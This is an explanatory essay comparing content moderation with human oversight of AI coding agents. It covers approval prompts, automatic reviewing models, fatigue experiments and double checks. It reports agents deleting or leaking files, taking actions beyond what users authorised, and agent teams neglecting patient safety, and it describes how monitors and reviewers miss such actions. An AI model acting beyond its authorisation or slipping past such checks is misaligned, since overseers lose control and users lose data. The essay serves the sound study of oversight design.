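Moderators may also have less control with Rules Hub than with keyword rules. They can read a keyword rule and work out exactly why it removed a post. With Rules Hub, they can read the log, but Reddit supplies the model and could change how it behaves in thousands of communities at once. According to The Next Web, Reddit intends all trusted automation to eventually run inside its own systems, which would make it harder for moderators to use an independent alternative.

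*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that moderators deliberate, hear appeals and interpret what their community values, while AI can only rely on the past. Jev did better when it could copy what moderators had already decided, which partly supports this argument. The argument is strongest for new situations, where there are no past decisions to copy, and weaker for spam messages that have already been posted many times.

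Refusing automation also burdens people who are already short of time. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human* (Gilbert, 2026) describes volunteer moderators as overworked and poorly supported. Gilbert is a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history. The moderators there used to spend their time judging expertise. Since late 2022, they have also had to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

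The team sometimes mistakes real people for bots and bans them. It has an appeals system, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after a false accusation. So AI should be compared with the realistic alternative, not with an ideal moderator who has plenty of time. That alternative may be a tired volunteer who makes the same kind of mistake, or a report that nobody reads for three days.

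Automation is more likely to help overloaded moderators if it removes simpler work, such as repeated spam, and leaves them more time for judgements such as whether a post was written by AI. Detecting AI-written text is a large part of r/AskHistorians' new workload, but that doesn't justify automating it, because a program that did it badly would produce more false accusations and more appeals.

### When is automatic removal justified?

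Automatic removal is easiest to defend when software has all the information it needs to apply the rule. It can recognise a banned link or an exact copy of a message that moderators have already removed, but it can't tell from a glowing review whether the reviewer owns the shop. Under a rule against self-promotion, software might therefore remove known spam automatically and send other suspected violations to moderators for review.

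The required precision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a bad post is λ times as bad as removing a good one, automatic removal does more good than leaving posts up when more than 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of the removals are correct. That means more than half if the two mistakes are equally bad (λ = 1), and more than 80% if a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed violation (λ = 1/4). Automatic removal also has to be better than sending doubtful posts to the queue for a person to review, and it usually is only when precision is very high or a delay would do serious harm. When a delay would do serious harm, hiding the post until a person decides may prevent it without making the AI's decision final.

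Testing a rule on old posts is a sensible first step, but it measures agreement with earlier decisions, including any mistakes in them. Before turning on automatic removal, a team could run a trial in which the software sends its proposed removals to the moderators' queue. Moderators would judge a random sample without seeing the AI's answer. If they check 300 proposed removals and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 20 proposed removals a day, this would take 15 days.

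They should also check some of the posts the software left alone, because a program that removes almost nothing can have high precision. Both checks need repeating when moderators rewrite the rule or the company replaces the model.

Authors still need to know that software removed their post and be able to reach a person who can restore it. Moderators need an off switch like ClueBot NG's, which works even when the program's operators are unavailable. People must also be able to do the work while the program is off. Wikipedia's volunteers managed this in 2011, but they had been working without the bot only a few months earlier.

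## Does more human approval make an AI agent safer?

Extra approval requests make an agent safer only if the person examines them without examining the other requests less. In the largest experiment described here, people refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, and a smaller share after a long run of requests. But in a smaller experiment, people who were asked to approve everything blocked at least as many unwanted actions as people who saw fewer requests.

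### How agents ask for permission

The simplest arrangement is one-off approval, in which the agent pauses before each command or file change until the user accepts or refuses it. This was the default in Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, when *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot ask before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor don't.

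Users who tire of answering approval requests can give standing permission, which may be much broader than the request that prompted it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex proposed a dense one-line script and offered not to ask again about the editing command it contained. Accepting would have let Codex use that command on other files later without asking. Users can also turn off approval requests altogether, which some call "YOLO mode". A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

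Automatic modes put a second AI model in the user's place. Claude Code's version became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. As Anthropic described it in March, it works in four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A model makes a quick check of everything else and flags whatever might be dangerous.
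3. The model examines the flagged actions more carefully and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway it.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

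*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a similar mode in Amazon's coding agent Kiro that also asks the user whenever the reviewing model is unsure. Cursor reports that its automatic mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

Besides approving individual commands, a user can review the agent's whole plan before it starts, or watch it work and interrupt.

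### What people do with the requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and Kiro's users approved 97.1% in a sample week. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate can't show whether users refused the right requests. Both companies nevertheless treat such figures as a sign that people have stopped paying attention.

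Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They evidently engage more with plans than with commands, though many may reject a plan because they prefer a different solution, not because they noticed a danger. Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee that every later command will follow it.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true share is probably higher.

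The same survey suggests that people ration their attention instead of simply losing it. About three quarters looked more closely at requests for writes, deletions or extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Besides reviewing requests, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards.

Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents suggest the same thing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Some of the increase in interruptions may arise because people who approve every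 command can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came before any damage.

Missing approval requests and uninformative ones both contribute to real losses. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to attacks that would make them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge the command, and some involved both. These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people seldom report a command they refused.

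### Can people spot a dangerous command?

For the experiment behind its change of default, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

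Anthropic also reports that people blocked only six commands that automatic mode allowed. This implies that people and automatic mode together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a typical tester's approval to automatic mode would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so limiting the number of requests per session would not have fixed the main problem.

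The decline may also partly reflect who was tested. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, and people who reach 50 requests may be those who click fastest. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than a programmer would be with the company's database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review beats constant requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

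Psychologists have studied similar lapses since the 1940s in people watching instruments for occasional signals. Detection tends to fall the longer people watch, and people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Anthropic's testers faced both conditions, with one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of rarity.

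The smaller experiment had different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

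| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for such actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model passes some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The reviewing model approved only actions that the tasks required, so its users could still object to any unwanted action. They saw little more than half as many requests, yet they didn't refuse more of the unwanted ones. The gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, and eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but the result doesn't support the idea that people automatically scrutinize requests more when they see fewer of them.

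People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, even though they felt as much in control as the others. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the requests they received. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan randomly assigned only part of this group and recruited the rest later. Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 people in the group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and the call could well have been useful.

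### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many actions software should refer to a person whose attention runs down. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to the 25th review. Each review after that lowers reliability by 0.02, so it falls to 0.6 at the 45th review and 0.2 at the 65th, then stays at 0.2.

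The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, and Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because its score is too low or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
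|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The last column is easy to check roughly by hand. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions misses none of the dangerous ones among the first 25, about 41% among the next 40 and 80% among the last 60. That averages 52% if dangerous actions are evenly spread. The simulation's 57% is higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

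Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people's behaviour, so the simulation can't establish that people behave this way. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and two thirds of them counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary use. Turan labelled the actions without an independent human reviewer, and had three AI personas label them too to see how debatable the labels were. Agreement among the personas had a kappa of 0.52, and the "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe.

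The curve also differs from Anthropic's measurements. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. The formula has no term for rest, so the reviewer would be just as unreliable the next morning.

### When is one more request worth making?

The capacity model does show what an extra request costs. Suppose a reviewer is about to make review number l, with N requests still to come, and the software could insert one more. If the extra action has a probability p of being dangerous, asking about it catches a danger with probability p × r(l). But it also pushes every later request back one place. If each of those has an average probability q of being dangerous, the expected loss is q × (r(l) − r(l + N)). Asking therefore helps only when

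p ÷ q > 1 − r(l + N) ÷ r(l)

If a reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, adding a tenth does no harm when only 15 more will follow. If 40 will follow, reliability falls to 0.5 by the end, and the tenth request helps only if its action is more than half as likely to be dangerous as the later ones. Where some mistakes are much worse than others, p and q should stand for expected harm, so a command that could delete a customer database may justify a request even if it is probably safe.

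The rule depends on how steeply the reviewer's reliability falls, not on how high it starts. The fall from 17% to 5% that Anthropic measured would put the threshold at about 0.7 for an early request in a long session. Routine requests would then do net harm, even though the reviewer catches few dangers at any stage. This is a rough estimate from two averages, and Yan's results suggest that an extra request may do almost no harm in a short session.

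People who approve an agent's actions can run out of time before they run out of attention. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At those rates, one agent would take up four fifths of a person's time, and two agents would generate 16 seconds of reviewing every ten seconds. The agents would have to wait, or the person would have to read less. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and that some of the company's agents work through the night. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list ways such systems fail, including oversight that saturates faster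 than people can intervene.

### Software as the first reviewer

Automatic review can make each request that reaches a person more likely to matter. In its March tests, Anthropic found that its reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Suppose that 10 actions out of 10,000 are dangerous. A person who had to approve every action would see one dangerous request in every thousand. If the person saw only the actions the model flagged, they would review about 48 requests, of which eight, or one in six, would be dangerous. They would never see the other two dangerous actions. Reviewing everything by hand would catch more only if the person noticed over 83% of the dangerous actions, and Anthropic's testers noticed a far smaller share.

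The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so they should be better than software at judging whether they authorised an action.

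Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But people don't choose between the modes at random. One engineer told Vorwerck that he switches from automatic mode to checking every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is riskier.

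His habit follows Anthropic's advice, which is still to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Other users also want to approve messages to colleagues themselves. An engineering manager at the health company Garner Health configured automatic mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These users reserve personal approval for a few actions that are hard to undo.

### How similar is the moderation queue?

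Approving an agent's actions and working through a moderation queue are most alike in their pace. A moderator who spends four seconds on each post has little chance to investigate one that looks ordinary, and a hurried programmer has the same problem with an agent's actions. In both jobs, people are also tempted to hand more decisions to software as the volume grows. Turan says the capacity model should fit borderline moderation decisions, among other cases, but there appears to be no study of whether moderators become less accurate as they work through a queue.

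Moderation queues and approval prompts are less alike in how items reach the reviewer. A post usually enters the queue because a member or a filter suspected something, while an agent that asks about every command sends its user mostly harmless ones. The moderation queue is therefore closer to a system that reviews an agent's actions automatically and refers some of them to a person.

A moderator can also leave a difficult report for a colleague, and can restore a wrongly removed post later. But a programmer who leaves a request unanswered stops the agent's work, which puts pressure on them to approve it. Wrongly approving a request may also do permanent damage. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recoverable, some or all of the files were permanently lost.

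### What would make a request informative?

Most approval requests show a command, and the user has to work out what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary-looking command to build a program. A malicious component hidden in the project could use the build to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and the user couldn't detect this by reading the request more carefully.

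Their answer is a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can run the build without asking, and the user later sees which files it changed. The system requests approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading the key, because disclosing a secret can't be undone. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests. But the system covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment. A user could also accept the final list without reading it.

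Showing an action's effects in plain language isn't enough either. Yan's participants saw clear descriptions that included amounts and recipients, yet those who were asked about every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The descriptions didn't indicate that these actions went beyond the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent can technically do from what the user intended, and show whether an action is reversible. They also suggest letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single command, so that the agent doesn't try a variation of it. Neither study tested these changes.

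For the programmer whose disk was full, an informative request would show that the command will permanently delete a folder, that some of the files in it have no other copy, and that the programmer had asked only why the program wouldn't build. The programmer could then refuse without understanding the command. Checking for backups before asking would be slower than displaying the command, but the software would need to check only for deletions it couldn't reverse.

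## Do two overseers catch more of a machine's errors than one?

Two overseers sometimes catch far more of a machine's errors than one. But in several experiments, people who knew that someone else was watching the same machine checked it less, and the pair did little or no better than one person.

No moderation study appears to have measured how many of a filter's mistakes two moderators catch compared with one, and the tests of second opinions described earlier were mostly simulations. Psychologists have tested the question more directly by asking people to monitor automated systems alone or in pairs.

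Two people working independently are a useful benchmark. If each catches 70% of errors, both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair catches 91%. This assumes that either person can flag an error alone, unlike in a panel, where a majority has to agree.

### Two people watching the same machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and to follow the aid when it was wrong. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

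The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of events, as these participants did, and their misses were independent, both would miss only about 10% of events.

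The pairs weren't an ideal test of a second overseer, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and only the pilot could press the buttons. Showing a "Verify" message beside each instruction didn't help either, nor did warning people beforehand that checking was compulsory. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

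A partner may add so little because people try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this effort in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, using 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. The automation reported on the plant's reaction chambers 144 times over 48 minutes. Participants could check each report against the raw readings while doing two other tasks.

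People working alone fully checked an average of 112 reports, while those who believed a partner was monitoring the same reports checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If each had kept checking at the solo rate and chosen reports independently, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how many reports people checked, not how many errors they caught.

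Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that included automation failures. People who expected to be evaluated only as a team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together a pair did no better than one person.

Some arithmetic shows how a loss of this size can cancel out the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches a share d of failures, and each member of a pair catches only k × d. If they miss failures independently, the pair catches 1 − (1 − kd)², which is more than d only when

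d < (2k − 1) ÷ k²

With k = 0.75, the limit is about 89%, so the pair would beat a person who catches 60% of failures alone, but not one who catches 90%. If sharing the job halves each person's detection rate, the pair never does better than one person. The losses can accumulate in larger groups. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In this calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but bigger crews eventually do worse.

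### Making each person answerable

In the 2018 experiments, the problem disappeared when members of a pair expected feedback on their own performance. Each then monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person. Expecting the feedback was enough, since it was due only after the experiment.

Accountability doesn't always have this effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant difference when they made pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulation. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Putting two overseers' names on an AI agent's approval form may therefore achieve little unless both expect someone to look at their individual records.

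### Seeing the first person's verdict

Many double checks happen one after the other, and the second person may or may not be told what the first decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both arrangements.

In the first experiment, 60 people searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but neither inspector could see the other's findings. People in pairs made as much effort as people working alone. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 across all the images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

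In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images, but the last quarter had no marks even though it still contained targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised fewer false alarms. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%. Blind pairs had found 70% at the same stage of the first experiment, so hiding the verdict made little difference.

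The partners' computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining two people's results afterwards. With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate advantage for blind checking.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found that seeing the first checker's verdict did more harm. In one set of experiments, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing other tasks. Second checkers did much less checking when they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable colleague, but not when those verdicts were hidden. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both cases. In another study, people reviewing a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it. They did not reduce their effort when the first reviewer was less reliable.

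Overseers of AI agents usually have other work to do, so the experiments that gave people several tasks are probably more relevant. Hiding the first overseer's verdict from the second has little downside, and it prevents the second from relying on a colleague who is nearly always right.

### When both people trust the machine

Hiding one person's verdict from the other doesn't help if both have already seen the machine's. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five.

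People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet those checking after the robot spent as long on the boards and uncovered as much of each picture. They seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them, so a company that timed its overseers might not detect this kind of inattention.

This experiment had only one person check after the machine, so it doesn't show what a second person would add. But if both people pay less attention when the machine raises no alert, they will tend to miss the same errors. Another experiment in Skitka's report, with 80 students, shows how strong this influence can be. Students who had the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those who had to watch the gauges without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

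The aid was still useful. On the 88 events where it gave correct advice, people who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for those without it. Pairing someone who uses the aid with someone who doesn't might help. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on only about 1% of events of either kind. Two people using the aid would both miss about 17% of the unannounced events, and probably more because they would rely on the same source. None of these experiments tested pairs with different information, so this advantage is a prediction.

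### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 relevant studies and concluded there was too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and one of those measured only whether nurses followed the procedure.

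Of the other two studies, a Finnish one observed 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The other was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Among those who had to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose and all caught a wrong drug. Among those who did a single check, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug.

The review counts the simulation as finding no significant association, but its results are better described as promising and imprecise. The two groups also gave different drugs. The double-checking group gave insulin, which nurses may handle more carefully whatever the rules require. In that group, nurses caught both errors more often when the second nurse worked independently than when the first nurse told the second what to expect. Some junior nurses failed to correct a senior colleague's mistake.

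Independent checks are rare in practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 1.0% of those received an independent one. For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result.

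Compulsory double checks made no detectable difference to errors. This is evidence against the kind of check the nurses did, but it is little evidence about independent checks. When double checks were optional, nurses did them for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This may be because nurses were good at choosing the doses that needed a second look, or because more careful nurses double-checked more often.

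In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with the review that good studies are scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using double checks selectively. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip these checks when they are busy, when no colleague is available or when the risk seems low. They recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

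### A legal requirement for two people

The EU's AI Act makes double checking compulsory for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

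The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

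The Act originally set this requirement to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this category of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the date in the current text of the law.

Both people must confirm a match, so either can prevent action on a false one. If each wrongly accepted 20% of false matches and they judged independently, only 4% would get past both. But they are judging a match that the same software proposed, and a close resemblance that misleads one person may well mislead the other. The word "separately" suggests that each should reach their own conclusion, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. Without a rule on this, the check could become a formality, like many of those in the children's hospital.

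### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents?

AI agents can also leave a problem for others to deal with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

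The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, teams scored 59 points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 points for the two least capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower. These gaps are partly due to teams balancing safety and cost differently, since a program that treats fewer patients also costs less.

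The researchers attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the behaviours explained much less of the gap for the news recommender.

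Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's average score on the sepsis task by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models.

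Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and the agents were dividing up a job, not watching the same machine. The results therefore only suggest the hypothesis that, for human overseers, giving one person responsibility for an agent's overall conduct and the power to intervene works better than telling ten people they are all responsible. Naming a lead might also make the other nine less careful, which an experiment with people would need to measure.

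### When is a second overseer worth the cost?

The value of a second check depends on how common serious errors are, how many the first person misses and how many of those the second person catches. In Cymek's blind experiment, the second inspector found about 11 more targets in 39 minutes of extra searching, or one every three and a half minutes. Targets were rare, but the first inspector missed most of them.

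Double-checking drugs seems much less productive. Westbrook and colleagues found that double checks took 107 hours per 1,000 doses. In a trial of 129,234 doses described in Koyama's review, wards recorded 0.86 fewer errors per 1,000 doses when nurses double-checked. These figures imply about 124 hours of checking for each error prevented. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial, which relied on charts and voluntary reports, recorded only about three errors per 1,000 doses, while other research finds errors in 20% to 25% of doses.

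For an AI agent, a second review makes most sense after software has picked out the suspicious actions. In the previous section's example, that left about 48 requests out of 10,000 actions, eight of them dangerous. At the nurses' pace of 6.4 minutes per check, a second review of those 48 would take about five hours, compared with more than 1,000 hours for all 10,000. If the first person missed half of the eight and the second independently caught half of the rest, the second review would stop two more dangerous actions. That would be worth the time if either could destroy a customer database, but probably not if a colleague could undo both in a minute.

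A company can test whether its second overseers catch errors that the first ones miss. Airports insert fake images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags so that screeners see threats more often. A company could similarly insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many the second person catches after the first has approved them. If the second person catches almost none, the company would do better to move that person to a different shift, where there may be nobody watching.

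Even a good second overseer needs to check different information from the first. When the coding agent in the first section asks to delete a folder, a colleague who rereads the command will probably make the same mistake as the programmer. The colleague has a much better chance of saving the test data by checking whether the files have a backup, without knowing what the programmer decided.

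## How could authority over AI agents be divided?

Lessons from moderation apply to AI agents only as far as moderating a community resembles overseeing agents. Turan's capacity model is meant for both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes detailed proposals for organising overseers' work, but it draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction, not moderation. The rest of the comparison is inference, and so is the division of powers based on it.

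### What the two jobs share

Moderating online communities and overseeing AI agents both involve more activity than people can read, rules that depend on context, and a minority of hard cases. These similarities support using a common moderation arrangement for agents, in which software handles routine cases and passes doubtful ones to people. They are less useful for deciding which people should handle the doubtful cases, because overseers work under different conditions from moderators.

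### Where the comparison breaks down

A rude comment does its harm gradually, as people read it, but an agent can do permanent damage in under a second, for example by deleting the only copy of a folder. This strengthens the case for approving actions beforehand rather than reviewing them afterward, at least for actions that nobody can reverse. It also makes limits on agents' speed more valuable.

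Stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than banning a person by mistake. The person may feel insulted and never come back, while the agent can resume where it left off. Several Twitch moderators wanted a colleague's agreement before imposing a severe penalty, but an overseer has less reason to wait for agreement before stopping an agent. The main exception is an agent halfway through a job such as moving customer records between databases, where a sudden stop could leave both databases incomplete.

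Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes. Suppose a company runs 50 copies and each has a 2% chance of mishandling an unusual request. If their mistakes were independent, an average of one copy would fail, and the chance of ten or more failing would be less than one in a million. If the copies shared every mistake, all 50 would fail together 2% of the time. Real copies fall between these extremes because their instructions and files differ.

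The argument for local autonomy is weaker when agents run on the same model, because they can share the same mistakes. Giving each department its own overseers does little to contain a fault in a model that every department uses, so a company also needs a way to stop all the copies at once. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots, so its approval is less reassuring.

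People who oversee AI agents often have a personal stake in the result. A moderator seldom gains anything from a particular post, but an employee may need the agent's work by Friday. Lessons that depend on volunteers' goodwill towards their community therefore apply less well to AI agents, while there is a stronger case for having someone other than the original decision-maker hear appeals.

Finally, an agent may harm people who have never heard of the company running it. Members of a subreddit can report a post, complain to the moderators or leave, but a supplier may not know that an agent was involved when its order is cancelled. Overseers therefore can't rely on outsiders to report problems the way moderators rely on members. They have to look for the damage themselves and give outsiders a way to complain.

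### Setting the rules

The organisation that deploys an agent should write the agent's rules, within limits set by the developer and the law, much as subreddit moderators write their own rules under Reddit's sitewide policy. Any one overseer on duty should be able to narrow the agent's permissions, but widening them should require two people, at least one of whom gains nothing from the agent's output.

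The reason for the difference is that overly strict rules soon draw complaints from people whose work has stopped, while overly loose rules may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Standing permissions, such as Codex's option not to be asked again about a command, also widen an agent's powers, and users see that option just when they are impatient to continue. Users could still add their own restrictions.

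Requiring a second person's approval causes delay, and employees who can't get an agent the access it needs may lend it their own passwords, which would be worse. A company can make this less likely by answering requests within a day and granting temporary permissions. The delay would also affect few decisions. If a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in a week and its rules change twice, only the two rule changes would wait for a second signature.

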